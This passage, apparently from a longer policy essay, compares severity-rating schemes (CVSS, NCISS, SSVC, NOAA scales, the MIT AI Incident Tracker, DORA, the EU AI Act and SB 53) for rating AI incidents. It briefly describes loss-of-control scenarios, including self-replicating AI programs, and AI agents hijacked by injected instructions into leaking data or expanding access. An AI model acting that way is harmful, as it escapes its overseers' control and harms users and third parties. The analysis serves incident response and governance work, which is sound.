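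The CDC could have multiplied the two axes together, since Reed and colleagues chart the expected number of deaths for each combination of infection rate and death rate. Suppose one virus makes 28% of Americans ill and kills 0.03% of them, while another makes 12% ill and kills 0.07%. In the US population of 2010, each would kill about 26,000 people. But the first would make 86 million people ill and could empty schools and offices, while the second would make 37 million ill, each of them more than twice as likely to die. Since both axes can be converted into deaths, the case for keeping them separate here rests on the different responses the two viruses call for. The CDC did aggregate within each axis, by taking the median score of several measures.

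### Three scales for storms from the Sun

The US National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA) has used three separate scales for space weather since 1999. Each has five levels and covers a different disturbance from the Sun. Pechkis, Ross and colleagues (2025) gathered the views of nearly 500 people for *Revisions to NOAA's Space Weather Scales*. The paper's examples show how differently power companies and airlines respond to space weather.

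| Scale | What NOAA measures | Main effects | Example of a response |
|---|---|---|---|
| G, geomagnetic storms | Disturbance of Earth's magnetic field | Power grids, satellites | At G5, a grid operator may bring lines and power plants back from maintenance |
| S, solar radiation storms | Flow of high-energy protons | Astronauts, satellites, polar radio | At S4, airlines advise aircraft to fly lower |
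| R, radio blackouts | X-rays from solar flares | Long-distance radio on Earth's sunlit side | Airlines consider routes with satellite coverage |

The three disturbances also come with very different amounts of warning. X-rays from a flare reach Earth in about eight minutes, so forecasters detect the flare just as it begins to disrupt radio. They can usually give one to three days' notice of a geomagnetic storm. An average of the three levels would not help a pilot who has lost radio contact or a grid operator with a day to prepare.

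Barbara Poppe, who explained the design for NOAA in 2000, gave another reason for keeping each scale simple. Scientists and operators around the world had to be able to rate an event independently and reach the same level, so each scale needed a repeatable physical measure. The drawback was that the scales left out duration and timing. Each scale works like the single-number hurricane categories, but NOAA never had to decide how much radiation is as bad as a given amount of magnetic disturbance.

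The levels do not match across the scales either. NOAA expects about 50 radiation storms at S1 in each 11-year solar cycle, but about 2,000 radio blackouts at R1. The scales therefore don't support treating every level 1 event as equally notable.

A few of the people Pechkis and colleagues consulted wanted a single alert instead of separate scales, which would tell users to look up the details for their own industry. Others complained that the separate scales predicted effects poorly. One power company measured 9 amps of unwanted current in its grid during a G4 storm, but between 12 and 20 amps during three weaker G3 storms. A separate axis helps only if it measures something close to what its users care about. The G scale rates the disturbance of the whole planet's magnetic field, but the danger to a grid depends on local conditions.

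### Urgency, severity and certainty in public warnings

The Common Alerting Protocol is a standard digital format for warnings about any hazard, from tornadoes to industrial fires. More than 130 emergency managers and technical experts began designing it in 2001, and the standards body OASIS adopted it in 2004. OASIS's *Common Alerting Protocol Version 1.2* requires the format to describe an event by three separate ratings:

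- **Urgency:** the time available to prepare.
- **Severity:** the intensity of the impact.
- **Certainty:** confidence in the observation or prediction.

A tornado that may hit a town in ten minutes and a flood that will almost certainly arrive next week could both deserve a warning, but people need to respond to them differently. The same message also has to work for sirens, phones, broadcasters and road signs. A single priority level built into the message would suit few of them, because sounding a siren that wakes a whole town needs a stricter test than posting a notice on a website.

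The format therefore lets whoever receives the message choose the rule. *Anatomy of a CAP Alert Message*, a World Meteorological Organization lesson, describes a program that sets off a siren only for certain combinations of the three ratings. *Universal App* (Christian, 2015) describes how Red Cross phone apps identify "high priority" warnings, which require people to act immediately or within the next hour. Two systems can therefore respond differently to the same alert without changing its ratings.

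For asteroid 2024 YR4, this format would have given separate ratings for the force of the impact, its probability and the eight years left to prepare. The probability rating would still have been ambiguous, because WMO's *CAP Alert Elements* defines "Possible" as a probability below 50% and "Unlikely" as "not expected to occur", and a 3% chance of impact fits both.

### Thirteen kinds of harm in the MIT tracker

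Among AI schemes, MIT's AI Incident Tracker comes closest to a pure profile, giving each incident 13 ratings and no total. Simon Mylius developed the tool behind it as a fellow at the Centre for the Governance of AI. Mylius (2025) explains in *Scalable AI Incident Classification* that MIT's existing taxonomy of AI risks had no specific categories for harms such as deaths, financial losses and property damage.

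Mylius therefore based ten categories on the AI harm taxonomy of the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research centre at Georgetown University. Five cover physical harm, financial loss, and damage to infrastructure, to property and to the environment. The other five are toxic or malicious content, differential treatment, violations of human or civil rights, harm to democratic norms and infringements of privacy. MIT has since added psychological harm, epistemic harm (damage to people's ability to know what is true) and child sexual exploitation and abuse.

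In the 2025 version, a language model first summarised the reports of an incident and listed the harms in each category. It then rated the severity of those harms from the list alone, because commentary in the original reports had led it to misclassify some incidents. The tool also saved a short reason for each decision so that people could investigate ratings that differed from their own.

Mylius writes that the scale does "not assert equivalence between harm levels across categories". A Catastrophic rating for privacy is worse than any lower rating for privacy, but the scale doesn't define how it compares with a Catastrophic rating for physical harm. A weighted mean and the maximum rule both compare levels across axes, so anyone who applies either to the tracker has to add the missing equivalence. The OECD's ladder does include one, because it gives serious harm to property the same grade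 as serious harm to health.

### Kinds of harm and properties of harm

Each of the tracker's axes is a kind of harm, whereas reversibility and breadth are properties that any harm can have. A bank can refund a wrongful charge but may not be able to restore a family's lost home, though both are financial harms. In *Beyond Attack-Success Rate*, a paper on AI agents, Owiredu-Ashley (2026) similarly calls a harm's category and its severity "orthogonal". For example, a privacy harm can be a draft the user can still discard or a disclosure to outsiders that nobody can take back.

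Much of the disagreement about separate axes comes from mixing axes for kinds of harm with axes for properties of any harm, such as reversibility and breadth. One critic may complain that 13 axes are too many, and another that the same scheme omits reversibility, but the first is objecting to the list of kinds and the second to the list of properties. Most incidents involve only a few kinds of harm, so raters using a long list of kinds would enter "none" for most of them. Reversibility and breadth can be rated for any harm, and those ratings always add some information.

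The argument about exchange rates applies mainly to kinds of harm. Properties such as breadth and harm to each person are often easier to combine. If 100,000 people each lose $20, the total loss is $2 million, and calculating it doesn't require comparing money with health. But it does require the actual quantities. A rater who has recorded only "level 4 for breadth, level 1 for harm to each person" can't recover the $2 million by multiplying 4 by 1.

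The practical argument applies to both types of axis. The kind of harm largely determines who should act, such as a financial regulator, a data protection authority or a hospital inspector. The harm's properties largely determine what to do and how quickly. Responders need to stop a harm that is still spreading, for example, but cannot repair one that is irreversible.

A complete profile would rate three properties for each of 13 kinds of harm. That makes 39 ratings per incident, far too many for an engineer to complete in the first hour. A more realistic form would have the rater tick the kinds of harm that occurred and rate the properties once for the whole incident. That would lose some detail when one incident causes both a small permanent injury and a large refundable loss.

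### Apollo Research's severity and persistence

Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, used two axes to compare scenarios in which people lose control of an AI system (Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues, 2025, *Degrees, Dynamics, and Preparedness*). The team reviewed 130 works and found 40 such scenarios, but only 12 described the outcome concretely enough to estimate its economic cost. The team plotted those 12 by severity, which covers how many people are affected and how badly, and by persistence, which is how difficult the harm is to interrupt once it has begun.

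Persistence is closer to containment than to reversibility. It covers both stopping the AI system from doing more damage and stopping the harmful process it has started. Stix and colleagues compare this to stopping a row of dominoes partway through its fall, without standing the fallen ones back up. From the two axes they derive three degrees:

- **Deviation:** events that cause some harm or inconvenience but are relatively easy to contain. Their economic cost stays below about $1.4 billion, a threshold that Stix and colleagues adapted from an American assessment of national risks.
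- **Bounded loss of control:** events that cause great damage or suffering and are difficult, though still possible, to contain.
- **Strict loss of control:** events of the greatest possible severity and permanence, such as human extinction.

Apollo Research's summary *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025) argues that each degree of loss of control needs different legal obligations and responses. Treating them alike could lead governments to overreact to small failures and underprepare for serious crises.

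The distinction between severity and persistence is useful, but the plot does little to support it. Stix and colleagues found persistence too hard to cost separately, so they used the same dollar estimate for both axes. All 12 scenarios therefore have the same score on each axis and lie on a diagonal line. A single axis labelled "cost" would have shown the same thing. The cheapest scenario would cost about $30 billion, so none counts as a Deviation, although most of today's incidents would.

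The three degrees also follow this diagonal and leave out events that are high on one axis and low on the other. Suppose a trading agent loses $5 billion in an afternoon and its owner then switches it off. The loss is too large for the event to count as a Deviation, but the agent was too easy to stop for it to count as a Bounded loss of control. A program that keeps copying itself from server to server also falls outside the degrees if it is hard to stop but does almost no damage. In such cases, a government would learn more from two axes than from one.

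### Three questions folded into one scale

Owiredu-Ashley's Action-Graded Severity Scale rates what an AI agent does after an attacker has slipped instructions into the material it reads. The rating depends on whether the agent's action was reversible, whether it reached beyond the user to another party or shared data (scope), and whether it gave anyone new access or powers (privilege). The scale combines these three criteria into seven levels.

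| Level | What the agent did |
|---|---|
| L0 | Nothing harmful |
| L1 | Attempted a harmful action, but a safeguard blocked it |
| L2 | Completed a reversible action that affected only the user |
| L3 | Completed an irreversible action that affected only the user |
| L4 | Affected another party, an outside address or shared data |
| L5 | Expanded someone's access or powers |
| L6 | Completed a chain of harmful actions of increasing severity |

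Owiredu-Ashley combines the answers into one ordered scale because the scale has to support decisions about whether to release an agent. Existing tests usually report only whether an attack succeeded, so an agent that saves a harmless note for an attacker gets the same result as one that hands over a confidential file. An ordered scale separates these cases and still lets a developer compare two agents or two defences.

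The scale produces that order by checking privilege first, then scope, then reversibility. Three yes-or-no questions have eight possible combinations of answers, but a single completed action can receive only four levels, L2 to L5. Reversibility makes a difference only if the answers on privilege and scope are both no. An agent's action is L4 if it invites an attacker to a calendar event, even though the user can cancel the event, but only L3 if it permanently deletes the user's only copy of a file. Many users would rather have the unwanted invitation than lose the file. A company that worries most about leaks might prefer Owiredu-Ashley's order, but it would need the three original answers to see that other orders were possible.

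### Ranking incidents without a total

Critics object that regulators cannot rank incidents by their profiles. A regulator with 500 reports and enough staff for 20 investigations has to prioritize some, and a table of separate ratings does not determine which.

Defenders reply that a profile can often rank incidents without any weights. One incident **dominates** another if it is at least as bad on every axis and worse on at least one. Suppose the faulty eye-scan software had blinded 300 patients in one eye instead of one patient. On the three axes used earlier (harm to each person, breadth and irreversibility), the actual incident scored 4, 1 and 5, and the larger one might score 4, 2 and 5. The larger incident dominates because it is worse on breadth and equal on the other two axes. The wrong tax deadline scored 1, 5 and 1, so it neither dominates nor is dominated by either version of the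 eye-scan incident.

Dominance uses only the order of the levels, so it does not assume that the steps between them are equal. It also does not depend on how anyone weighs the axes. Every weighted mean with positive weights ranks the larger eye-scan incident above the smaller one. The maximum rule gives both incidents a 5, which loses the difference but does not reverse the order. People with very different values can therefore agree on this part of the ranking and argue only about the pairs that dominance does not rank.

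The number of incident pairs in which neither incident dominates the other grows quickly with the number of axes. If each of k axes had five equally likely levels and the axes were independent, the chance that one of two randomly chosen incidents dominates the other would be 2 × (0.6^k − 0.2^k).

| Number of axes | Pairs that dominance can rank |
|---|---|
| 2 | 64% |
| 3 | 42% |
| 5 | 15% |
| 13 | 0.3% |

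Dominance should rank more pairs of real incidents than this when harms tend to rise together, as they would if a fault that reaches more people is also harder to undo. In the MIT tracker, dominance can rank two incidents that caused only financial loss, but it can never rank one of those against an incident that caused only physical harm. A scheme that relies on dominance should therefore have few axes, or compare incidents only within one kind of harm.

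A partial ranking is often enough. The regulator can set aside any report that at least 20 others dominate, because no weighting of the axes would put it in the top 20. Different teams can then sort the remaining reports by the axis that concerns them. Security staff can start with the faults that are still spreading, and a compensation office can start with the worst injuries, without either team having to decide whether a lost eye is worse than four million wrong deadlines.

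A court that sets fines in proportion to harm needs to know which incidents are worse overall, and so does a minister with money for only one safety programme. Separate ratings leave them to decide for themselves how to weigh one kind of harm against another, and they may decide differently each time.

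## Recording the axes and computing a score from them

With a published rule, the court and the minister would not have to invent a new weighting for every case. The rule also offers a compromise between a single level and separate axes. Raters fill in a severity profile, the rule converts it to a number, and the organisation publishes the profile and the number. People who need a ranking can use the number, and those who disagree with the rule can apply a different one to the same ratings.

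The most widely used scheme of this kind is the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which security teams use to rate flaws in software and hardware. The Forum of Incident Response and Security Teams (FIRST), a nonprofit, has maintained it since 2005. FIRST's *Common Vulnerability Scoring System version 3.1 User Guide* requires, as a condition of use, that anyone who publishes a score also publish the ratings behind it. CVSS differs from an incident scale in that a flaw gets a score whether or not anyone has exploited it, so the score always concerns potential harm.

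### From eight ratings to one score

In CVSS version 3.1, which FIRST released in 2019, an analyst rates a flaw on eight metrics. Four describe how easy an attack would be. Three describe the damage to confidentiality (the attacker reads data), integrity (the attacker changes data) and availability (the attacker stops the system from working). The last metric, scope, records whether the damage can spread past a security boundary. The analyst writes the ratings as a **vector string**, an abbreviated severity profile.

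Heartbleed, a flaw disclosed in 2014, let attackers read passwords and encryption keys from the memory of web servers. *Desperately Seeking Severity* (Manion, 2017) gives Heartbleed's vector string, which begins AV:N/AC:L. This means the attack vector is the network and the attack complexity is low. The table spells out all eight ratings and gives the number that version 3.1 assigns to each.

| Metric | Rating for Heartbleed | Number |
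|---|---|---|
| Attack vector (AV) | Network: anyone on the internet can attack | 0.85 |
| Attack complexity (AC) | Low | 0.77 |
| Privileges required (PR) | None | 0.85 |
| User interaction (UI) | None | 0.85 |
| Scope (S) | Unchanged | Selects the formula |
| Confidentiality (C) | High: total or serious loss | 0.56 |
| Integrity (I) | None | 0 |
| Availability (A) | None | 0 |

For flaws with unchanged scope, NIST's *CVSS v3.1 Equations* gives these formulas:

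Impact = 6.42 × [1 − (1 − C) × (1 − I) × (1 − A)]

Exploitability = 8.22 × AV × AC × PR × UI

For Heartbleed, the impact is 6.42 × 0.56, or about 3.60. The exploitability is 8.22 × 0.85 × 0.77 × 0.85 × 0.85, or about 3.89. The base score is their sum, 7.48, which the rule rounds up to 7.5. Scores from 7.0 to 8.9 are High, and those of 9.0 or higher are Critical.

Heartbleed's two "None" ratings do not reduce the impact of the stolen passwords, as they would if the impact formula were an average, and any further damage would only raise it. But because the rule adds impact to exploitability, a flaw that is hard to exploit can get a low score even if the damage would be total. A flaw that gives an attacker complete control of a machine, but only if they can touch it, scores 6.8 if its other metrics match Heartbleed's. A flaw that causes only partial losses of all three kinds, but that anyone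 can exploit over the internet, scores 7.3.

The formula also treats the three kinds of damage as equally important. A flaw that shuts down a system completely but reveals nothing would score 7.5, the same as Heartbleed. Art Manion, an SEI researcher who helped develop CVSS, objected to this in TechTarget's *CERT/CC's Art Manion says CVSS scoring needs to be replaced*. He pointed out that when people's safety depends on a machine, a shutdown may be far worse than a leak, and said that users could not change the weighting.

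He was right about the base score but not about the whole system. CVSS has optional environmental metrics, which let an organisation multiply the value for each kind of damage by 1.5 if that damage matters a great deal to it, or by 0.5 if it matters little. A factory that cares mostly about keeping a controller running would get 9.3 for the shutdown flaw and 5.7 for the leak. A bank can calculate different scores from the same published ratings, which is what the compromise is supposed to allow.

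### The dispute over the formula

Manion worked at Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute (SEI), a federally funded research centre. In December 2018, SEI researchers argued in *Towards Improving CVSS* that organisations were misusing the score to measure risk and that it could be unreliable, as Security Intelligence reported.

The mathematical objection applies to any average of ordinal ratings. A total loss of confidentiality is worse than a partial loss, but nothing shows that the two should count as 0.56 and 0.22. The formula also combines such numbers across unrelated metrics, as if there were a known exchange rate between stolen data and the difficulty of an attack. *Prioritizing Vulnerability Response* (Spring, Householder and colleagues, 2021), in which SEI researchers propose decision trees as an alternative to CVSS, repeats the complaint that the maintainers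 had not justified the formula "either formally or empirically".

The maintainers of the Common Vulnerability Scoring System fitted its equation to expert opinion, according to *Measuring the Common Vulnerability Scoring System Base Score Equation* (Mell, Spring and colleagues, 2022). Experts sorted a sample of real flaws into five levels of severity. Mathematicians then wrote an equation that put each flaw's score as close as possible to the range for its level. Some scores still fell outside their range, by at most half a point.

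The result had some strange features, such as a term raised to the 15th power in the formula for flaws with changed scope. In version 3.0, this term sometimes made a worse flaw score lower. FIRST gives an example in which raising the damage to confidentiality from Low to High, with everything else the same, cut the environmental score from 5.6 to 5.5. The more damaging flaw was at least as bad on every axis, so it should never have scored lower. FIRST corrected the formula in version 3.1.

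Mell and colleagues, including Spring, one of the SEI critics, then tested whether the base formula matched its maintainers' judgment. Twelve maintainers compared 66 profiles in pairs and said which in each pair was more severe. The profiles covered 90% of the flaws in the US National Vulnerability Database. The researchers combined the answers into a single ranking and found that the CVSS scores differed from scores that fitted the ranking by only 0.13 points on average and 0.40 at most. Just one of the 66 profiles was in the wrong severity band.

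They agreed with the critics that the arithmetic was invalid in most cases, but argued that this was acceptable if people used the scores only to rank flaws. The test supports that defence for common flaws, but it favoured CVSS, because many sets of scores could have fitted the experts' ranking and Mell and colleagues chose the set closest to CVSS. They also left more than 2,400 rarer profiles untested. The experts also maintain CVSS, so their agreement with it does not show that a hospital or a factory would rank the flaws the same way.

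The study also weakened one of the earlier criticisms. Mell and colleagues explain that the half-point miss is only the furthest that any of the experts' sample flaws scored from its intended range. Spring and colleagues had treated it as an error margin around every score, which would make an 8.9 "really 60% high and 40% critical".

FIRST accepted the SEI's other complaint, that people read a severity score as a measure of risk. A severe flaw may pose little risk to a company if nobody is exploiting it or if the affected machine is not connected to anything. The version 3.1 guide therefore states that users should not assess risk with CVSS alone and should also consider their own systems and current threats.

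### How version 4.0 replaced the formula

FIRST released version 4.0 of CVSS on 1 November 2023 and stopped trying to write one equation that would reproduce expert opinion. According to FIRST's *CVSS v4.0 User Guide* (2023), the new version has about 15 million possible profiles, which the maintainers sorted into 270 groups of similar severity. Experts compared examples from different groups, and the maintainers used their answers to order the groups from least to most severe. The experts also decided where in this order each severity band should begin. The maintainers then spread the groups in each band across that band's available scores.

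To score a new flaw, a calculator looks up its group in a table and makes a small adjustment for differences within the group. Nobody has to assume that one rating is worth 0.22 and another 0.56. The table still depends on the values of the experts who ranked the groups, but it records their ranking directly instead of approximating it with an equation. However, readers can no longer tell from how the score is calculated why one profile outranks another.

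Version 4.0 also has **supplemental metrics**, which an analyst can record but which don't affect the score. They include whether a flaw could injure people and whether a system can recover after an attack. A flaw that leaves a machine beyond repair can therefore get the same score as one from which the machine recovers by itself, so readers have to check the profile to find out whether the damage is reversible.

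### A weighted mean for American cyber incidents

CISA's National Cyber Incident Scoring System (NCISS) rates incidents that have already happened, so it is closer to what an AI register would need. *Cyber Incident Classification in the OSCE Region* lists its eight categories. One is recoverability, with options ranging from recovery with existing resources to no recovery, as when a thief has posted private data online. CISA scores each answer and takes a weighted mean to get a number from 0 to 100. That number determines the incident's priority band, from white ("baseline negligible") to black ("emergency").

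The *NCISS Incident Scoring Demo* from US-CERT, CISA's former emergency response team, lets anyone try the method and change the settings. US-CERT calls the settings "notional" and encourages organisations to choose their own. The example below applies the demo's method to two cases, using invented ratings. In both, an attacker deletes a small clinic's archive of eye scans, but in the second the clinic has a backup.

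| Category | No backup | Backup |
|---|---|---|
| Functional impact (services disrupted) | 40 | 40 |
| Observed activity (how far the attack got) | 100 | 100 |
| Location of observed activity | 20 | 20 |
| Actor characterisation (who attacked) | 20 | 20 |
| Information impact | 60 | 60 |
| Recoverability | 100 | 0 |
| Cross-sector dependency | 0 | 0 |
| Potential impact | 10 | 10 |
| **Score with equal weights** | **44** | **31** |
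| **Score with triple weight on recoverability** | **55** | **25** |

With equal weights, permanently losing the archive adds only 12.5 points out of 100, the most that any of the eight categories can add. Giving recoverability three times the weight of the others increases the difference to 30 points, so the choice of weights largely decides how much permanent damage matters. CISA's own settings differ from the demo's, so outsiders can't use the demo to reproduce the government's scores, and publishing the method without the actual weights delivers only part of the compromise.

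The mean also mixes realised harm with potential harm and with facts about the attacker that are not harms. That is defensible for choosing which incident to deal with first, since a skilled attacker may do more damage later, but it would make NCISS a poor source of statistics on how much damage incidents have done.

A computed number makes it easier to combine reports from many victims of the same attack. *Quantifying the Severity of a Cybersecurity Incident for Incident Reporting* (Conard, 2024) proposes a scale that gives each affected organisation a single score, which officials then aggregate to rate the whole incident. Without these scores, officials would have to work out how to merge dozens of separate profiles.

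### A rule based on the worst harm

In *Dominant-Harm-Anchored Severity Scoring Engine for AI Incident Classification* (2026), Mukesh Kumar Singh proposes a different rule for AI security incidents. Each kind of harm has a weight, and the heaviest harm in an incident sets the base score. The other harms add half their combined weight, up to a fixed cap.

The table uses invented numbers to show why someone might prefer this to an average. It assumes five kinds of harm, one with a weight of 80 and four with a weight of 20 each, and caps the addition at 15 points.

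| Harms in the incident | Plain mean | Maximum rule | Singh's rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| One severe | 16 | 80 | 80 |
| Four minor | 16 | 20 | 35 |
| One severe and two minor | 24 | 80 | 95 |

The plain mean rates a single severe harm, such as a lost eye, the same as four minor ones, because the zeros for absent harms dilute the severe harm while the minor harms add up. Singh's rule gives the two incidents very different scores. Unlike the maximum rule, it also raises the score when an incident causes minor harms on top of the severe one.

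Because of later steps in the calculation, the cap on minor harms does not guarantee that a severe harm outranks them. After adding points for the circumstances of the attack, Singh multiplies the score by the larger of two factors, one for the number of people affected and one for how far the damage spread. In the example above, the four minor harms would score higher than the severe one if their factor were more than about 2.3 times as large. Some people would welcome that result for a fault that reaches millions of users.

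The final adjustment can only lower the score. It depends on the quality of the evidence, the progress of the investigation and how confidently investigators can say who was responsible. A catastrophic incident could receive a modest score in its first hours because nobody understands it yet. When confidence is low, Singh requires a human to review the decision on whether to notify regulators, which partly addresses this problem. A register could avoid it by reporting severity and certainty separately, as the Common Alerting Protocol does.

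Singh published the rule on Technical Disclosure Commons, a website where inventors describe their ideas so that nobody else can patent them. Singh proposes a scoring system but offers no evidence that its scores match expert judgment, whereas Mell and colleagues tried to show this for CVSS.

### Whether a low rating can cancel a high one

The rules differ most in how they treat an incident that is very bad in one respect and mild in others.

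| Rule | Can a low rating offset a high one? |
|---|---|
| Maximum rule, as in the nuclear scale | No |
| CVSS 3.1 base score | Not between kinds of damage, but a difficult attack can offset severe damage |
| CVSS 4.0 | Where the experts' ranking of the groups allows it |
| NCISS weighted mean | Yes, between any two categories |
| Singh's rule | Not between kinds of harm, but weak evidence can lower the whole score |

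Letting a low score on one axis offset a high score on another is reasonable when one axis measures how likely a harm is and the other measures how bad it would be. A security team with too many flaws to fix should probably start with the ones that attackers can reach. Offsetting is much harder to justify between two harms that have both happened. A patient who has lost an eye is no better off because the hospital's data stayed private, yet a weighted mean would lower the incident's score for that reason. A register that computes a score would do better to use the maximum rule, or the first step of Singh's rule, for harm that has occurred. It could let probability count for near misses if it records probability as a separate axis.

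### When people read only the number

Publishing the profile helps only if people read it. Security consultant Dave Aitel (2019) described CVSS as "just a buggy compression algorithm" for complex information in *CVSS is the worst compression algorithm ever*. FIRST tells analysts always to show the vector string with the score, so in principle the detail behind the score isn't lost, but many users seem to read only the number.

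Manion told TechTarget that "people take the base score, stop thinking about it, and run with that". His figures cover the flaws that the SEI's coordination centre published under version 2 of CVSS, for which it had filled in all the metrics. By the base score alone, 47% of them were High. Once analysts had added current threats and the conditions in which people used the software, only 8% were High and 62% were Low.

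Few organisations did that extra work. Rapid7 (2023), a security company, wrote that only the base metrics had been in practical use before version 4.0, because the optional ones took time and money that organisations might prefer to spend elsewhere. In version 4.0, FIRST tried to make the omission visible by labelling scores differently (FIRST, *Common Vulnerability Scoring System Version 4.0*). A score calculated from the base metrics alone is now a CVSS-B, and one that also includes threats and the user's environment is a CVSS-BTE.

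Some official rules require organisations to use the score rather than the profile. FIRST's version 3.1 guide warns against using the score alone to assess risk, but it also notes that merchants who process credit cards must show that none of their systems has a flaw with a score of 4.0 or higher. Risk Based Prioritization's *Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS)* quotes a similar rule from FedRAMP, the US government's programme for approving cloud services, which says that the base score "must be used as the original risk rating".

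When every flaw is expected to have a score, people can end up choosing ratings to fit the score they want. The developers of curl, a widely used tool for transferring data, had rated a flaw as low in severity without giving it a CVSS score. CISA then added a score of 9.1, which is Critical. In *CVSS is dead to us* (2025), curl's lead developer, Daniel Stenberg, describes asking CISA to lower it to 5.3, a score he could get the calculator to produce. He apparently started with a score he could accept and looked for ratings that would give it, although the ratings are meant to determine the score. Researchers have also found that evaluators often disagree about the ratings themselves.

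Defenders of CVSS blame its users. Pete Allor of the software company Red Hat said in CyberScoop's *Infosec pros* that the trouble came from "blind faith" in one score and from auditors who apply it everywhere. Sasha Romanosky, who helped create CVSS, conceded that any conversion from qualitative ratings to numbers will be imperfect but said that nobody had come up with anything better. Some specialists look beyond the score. In a reply to *CVSS is the worst compression algorithm ever*, one wrote that when a major flaw becomes public, one of the first things to find out is whether it lets an attacker run code or only crash a system.

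Most of this evidence comes from accounts by practitioners who did not measure how often people open the vector string. The official rules are firmer evidence because they make the score decisive, however carefully a company reads the profile. A regulator that adopted a computed score for AI incidents could prevent the score from being decisive by basing duties on the axes. For example, it could require a report whenever an incident causes irreversible injury, whatever its score.

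## Deciding by thresholds and questions instead of a severity score

A rule that requires a report for every irreversible injury doesn't use a severity score, and a regulator with enough rules like it might not need a score at all. People who hold the fourth position start from this idea. They list the decisions someone has to make after an incident, work out which facts would change each decision, and ask only about those facts. An engineer can then decide whether to cut off an agent's network access, and a company can determine whether it must file a report, without rating the incident's overall severity.

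### A decision tree for software flaws

The best-developed example is Stakeholder-Specific Vulnerability Categorization (SSVC), an alternative to CVSS from Spring and colleagues, the Software Engineering Institute researchers who criticised the CVSS formula. An analyst answers a few questions about a flaw, each with two or three possible answers, and the answers lead through a decision tree to an action. Software makers and the organisations that use their software have different trees because they have different decisions to make.

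CISA published its own version in 2022. It has four questions:

- **Exploitation:** Is anyone using the flaw in attacks? (No; no, but a working method is public; yes)
- **Automatable:** Can attackers automate the attack and repeat it against many targets? (No, yes)
- **Technical impact:** How much control over the software, or information from it, does an attacker gain? (Partial, total)
- **Mission and well-being:** How much would an attack harm the organisation's essential work or the public? (Low, medium, high)

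The answers lead to one of four actions. "Track" means fixing the flaw in the normal update cycle, and "Track*" means also watching it more closely. "Attend" means telling supervisors and fixing it sooner than usual, while "Act" means telling the organisation's leaders and fixing it as soon as possible. This is the part of the tree for flaws that attackers are already using:

| Automatable | Technical impact | Low stakes | Medium stakes | High stakes |
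|---|---|---|---|---|
| No | Partial | Track | Track | Attend |
| No | Total | Track | Attend | Act |
| Yes | Partial | Attend | Attend | Act |
| Yes | Total | Attend | Act | Act |

Suppose a hospital applies the tree to Heartbleed, the flaw that scored 7.5 under CVSS. Attackers are using it, and they can automate the attack. The technical impact is debatable, because Heartbleed only lets attackers read memory, but the passwords they find there might give them full control. The hospital's stakes are high, so it gets Act whichever answer it chooses. A hobby club with the same software and low stakes gets Attend either way. Only an organisation with medium stakes has to decide how serious the technical impact is.

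The tree still contains an aggregation rule. Its designers chose one of four actions for each of 36 combinations of answers, so the result comes from a lookup table that reflects their values, as in CVSS 4.0. But anyone can read a cell of the SSVC table and dispute it in plain terms, for example by arguing that a flaw under active attack should never get only the Track action. An organisation can then change that cell without changing the others. The output is also a recommendation to one organisation, so the hospital and the club can reach different results without disagreeing about Heartbleed.

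AI developers would need their own questions. For an engineer who sees an agent behaving strangely at night, the first questions in a decision tree might be whether the agent is still running and whether it can reach anything outside its test environment. If both answers are yes, the engineer cuts off the agent's access and wakes the security lead, whatever the agent has done so far. Questions about the damage can wait until morning because the answers would not change that first action.

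### Rules that count thresholds

Other fields use simpler rules. *Designing escalation criteria for international AI incident response* (Gomez, Ball and colleagues, 2026) reviews how several of them decide when an incident needs a wider response. Under the International Health Regulations, officials ask whether an outbreak is serious, whether it is unusual, whether it could spread internationally and whether it could lead to travel or trade restrictions. If at least two answers are yes, the country must notify the World Health Organization within 24 hours. Countries must always report four diseases, including smallpox and SARS, regardless of the answers.

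Humanitarian agencies used to give disasters one of three levels. In 2018 their coordinating body, the Inter-Agency Standing Committee, replaced the levels with a yes-or-no decision on whether to scale up the response. The agencies still consider five criteria: scale, urgency, complexity, capacity and risk of failure.

The European Union's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) applies a similar approach to computer failures at banks and other financial firms. Its thresholds include these:

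- **Clients:** more than 10% of the service's clients, or more than 100,000 of them
- **Duration:** more than 24 hours
- **Countries:** two or more member states
- **Cost:** more than €100,000

A firm must report an incident as "major" if it affects a critical service and crosses at least two thresholds. A malicious intrusion that could lead to data losses is enough without a second threshold. Firms must also assess repeated incidents together if they share a root cause and happen within six months.

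If a bank had made the invented tax app's mistake in a critical service, it would have crossed two thresholds, one for the four million affected clients and one for refunds of more than €100,000. The bank would have had to report the error even though it did little harm to any one person. DORA therefore lets moderate problems on different axes add up without assigning weights to the axes. However, a firm just over two thresholds has the same status as one far beyond all of them.

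### What triggers a report under AI laws

The new AI laws mostly treat one qualifying harm as enough to make an incident serious. The EU AI Act defines a serious incident as one that leads, directly or indirectly, to at least one of four outcomes: death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, infringement of obligations that protect fundamental rights, and serious harm to property or the environment. *AI Incident Reporting Starts Below The Serious Incident Line* (Hennis, 2026) sets out these outcomes and the reporting deadlines.

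California and New York require reports of "critical safety incidents" from companies that develop the most powerful models. The deadlines are as follows:

| Law | Event | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Disruption of critical infrastructure, or a widespread infringement | 2 days |
| EU AI Act | Death | 10 days |
| EU AI Act | Other serious incidents | 15 days |
| California SB 53 | Critical safety incident | 15 days |
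| California SB 53 | Critical safety incident with an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury | 24 hours |
| New York RAISE Act | Critical safety incident | 72 hours |

Under the European deadlines, a company has ten days to report a death but only two to report a failed power grid, presumably because officials can still limit the damage from the grid failure. The deadlines are not ordered by severity, so it would be hard to set them from a single severity level.

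These EU deadlines apply to providers of high-risk systems, such as AI used in hiring or education. For many of these systems, an amendment in July 2026 moved the duties of the organisations that use them to 2 December 2027. Hennis says the high-risk reporting regime is not yet live. A separate regime already applies to the most powerful general-purpose models. Their developers report to the EU's AI Office, and many have signed a code of practice with similar deadlines. Gomez and colleagues note that the code allows five days to report serious cybersecurity breaches, including the theft of model weights.

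The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), or SB 53, lists four types of critical safety incident:

1. Someone gains unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights, alters them or steals them, and this results in death or bodily injury.
2. A catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm. The law defines a catastrophic risk as one of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or of doing more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident of certain kinds.
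3. A developer loses control of a model, causing death or bodily injury.
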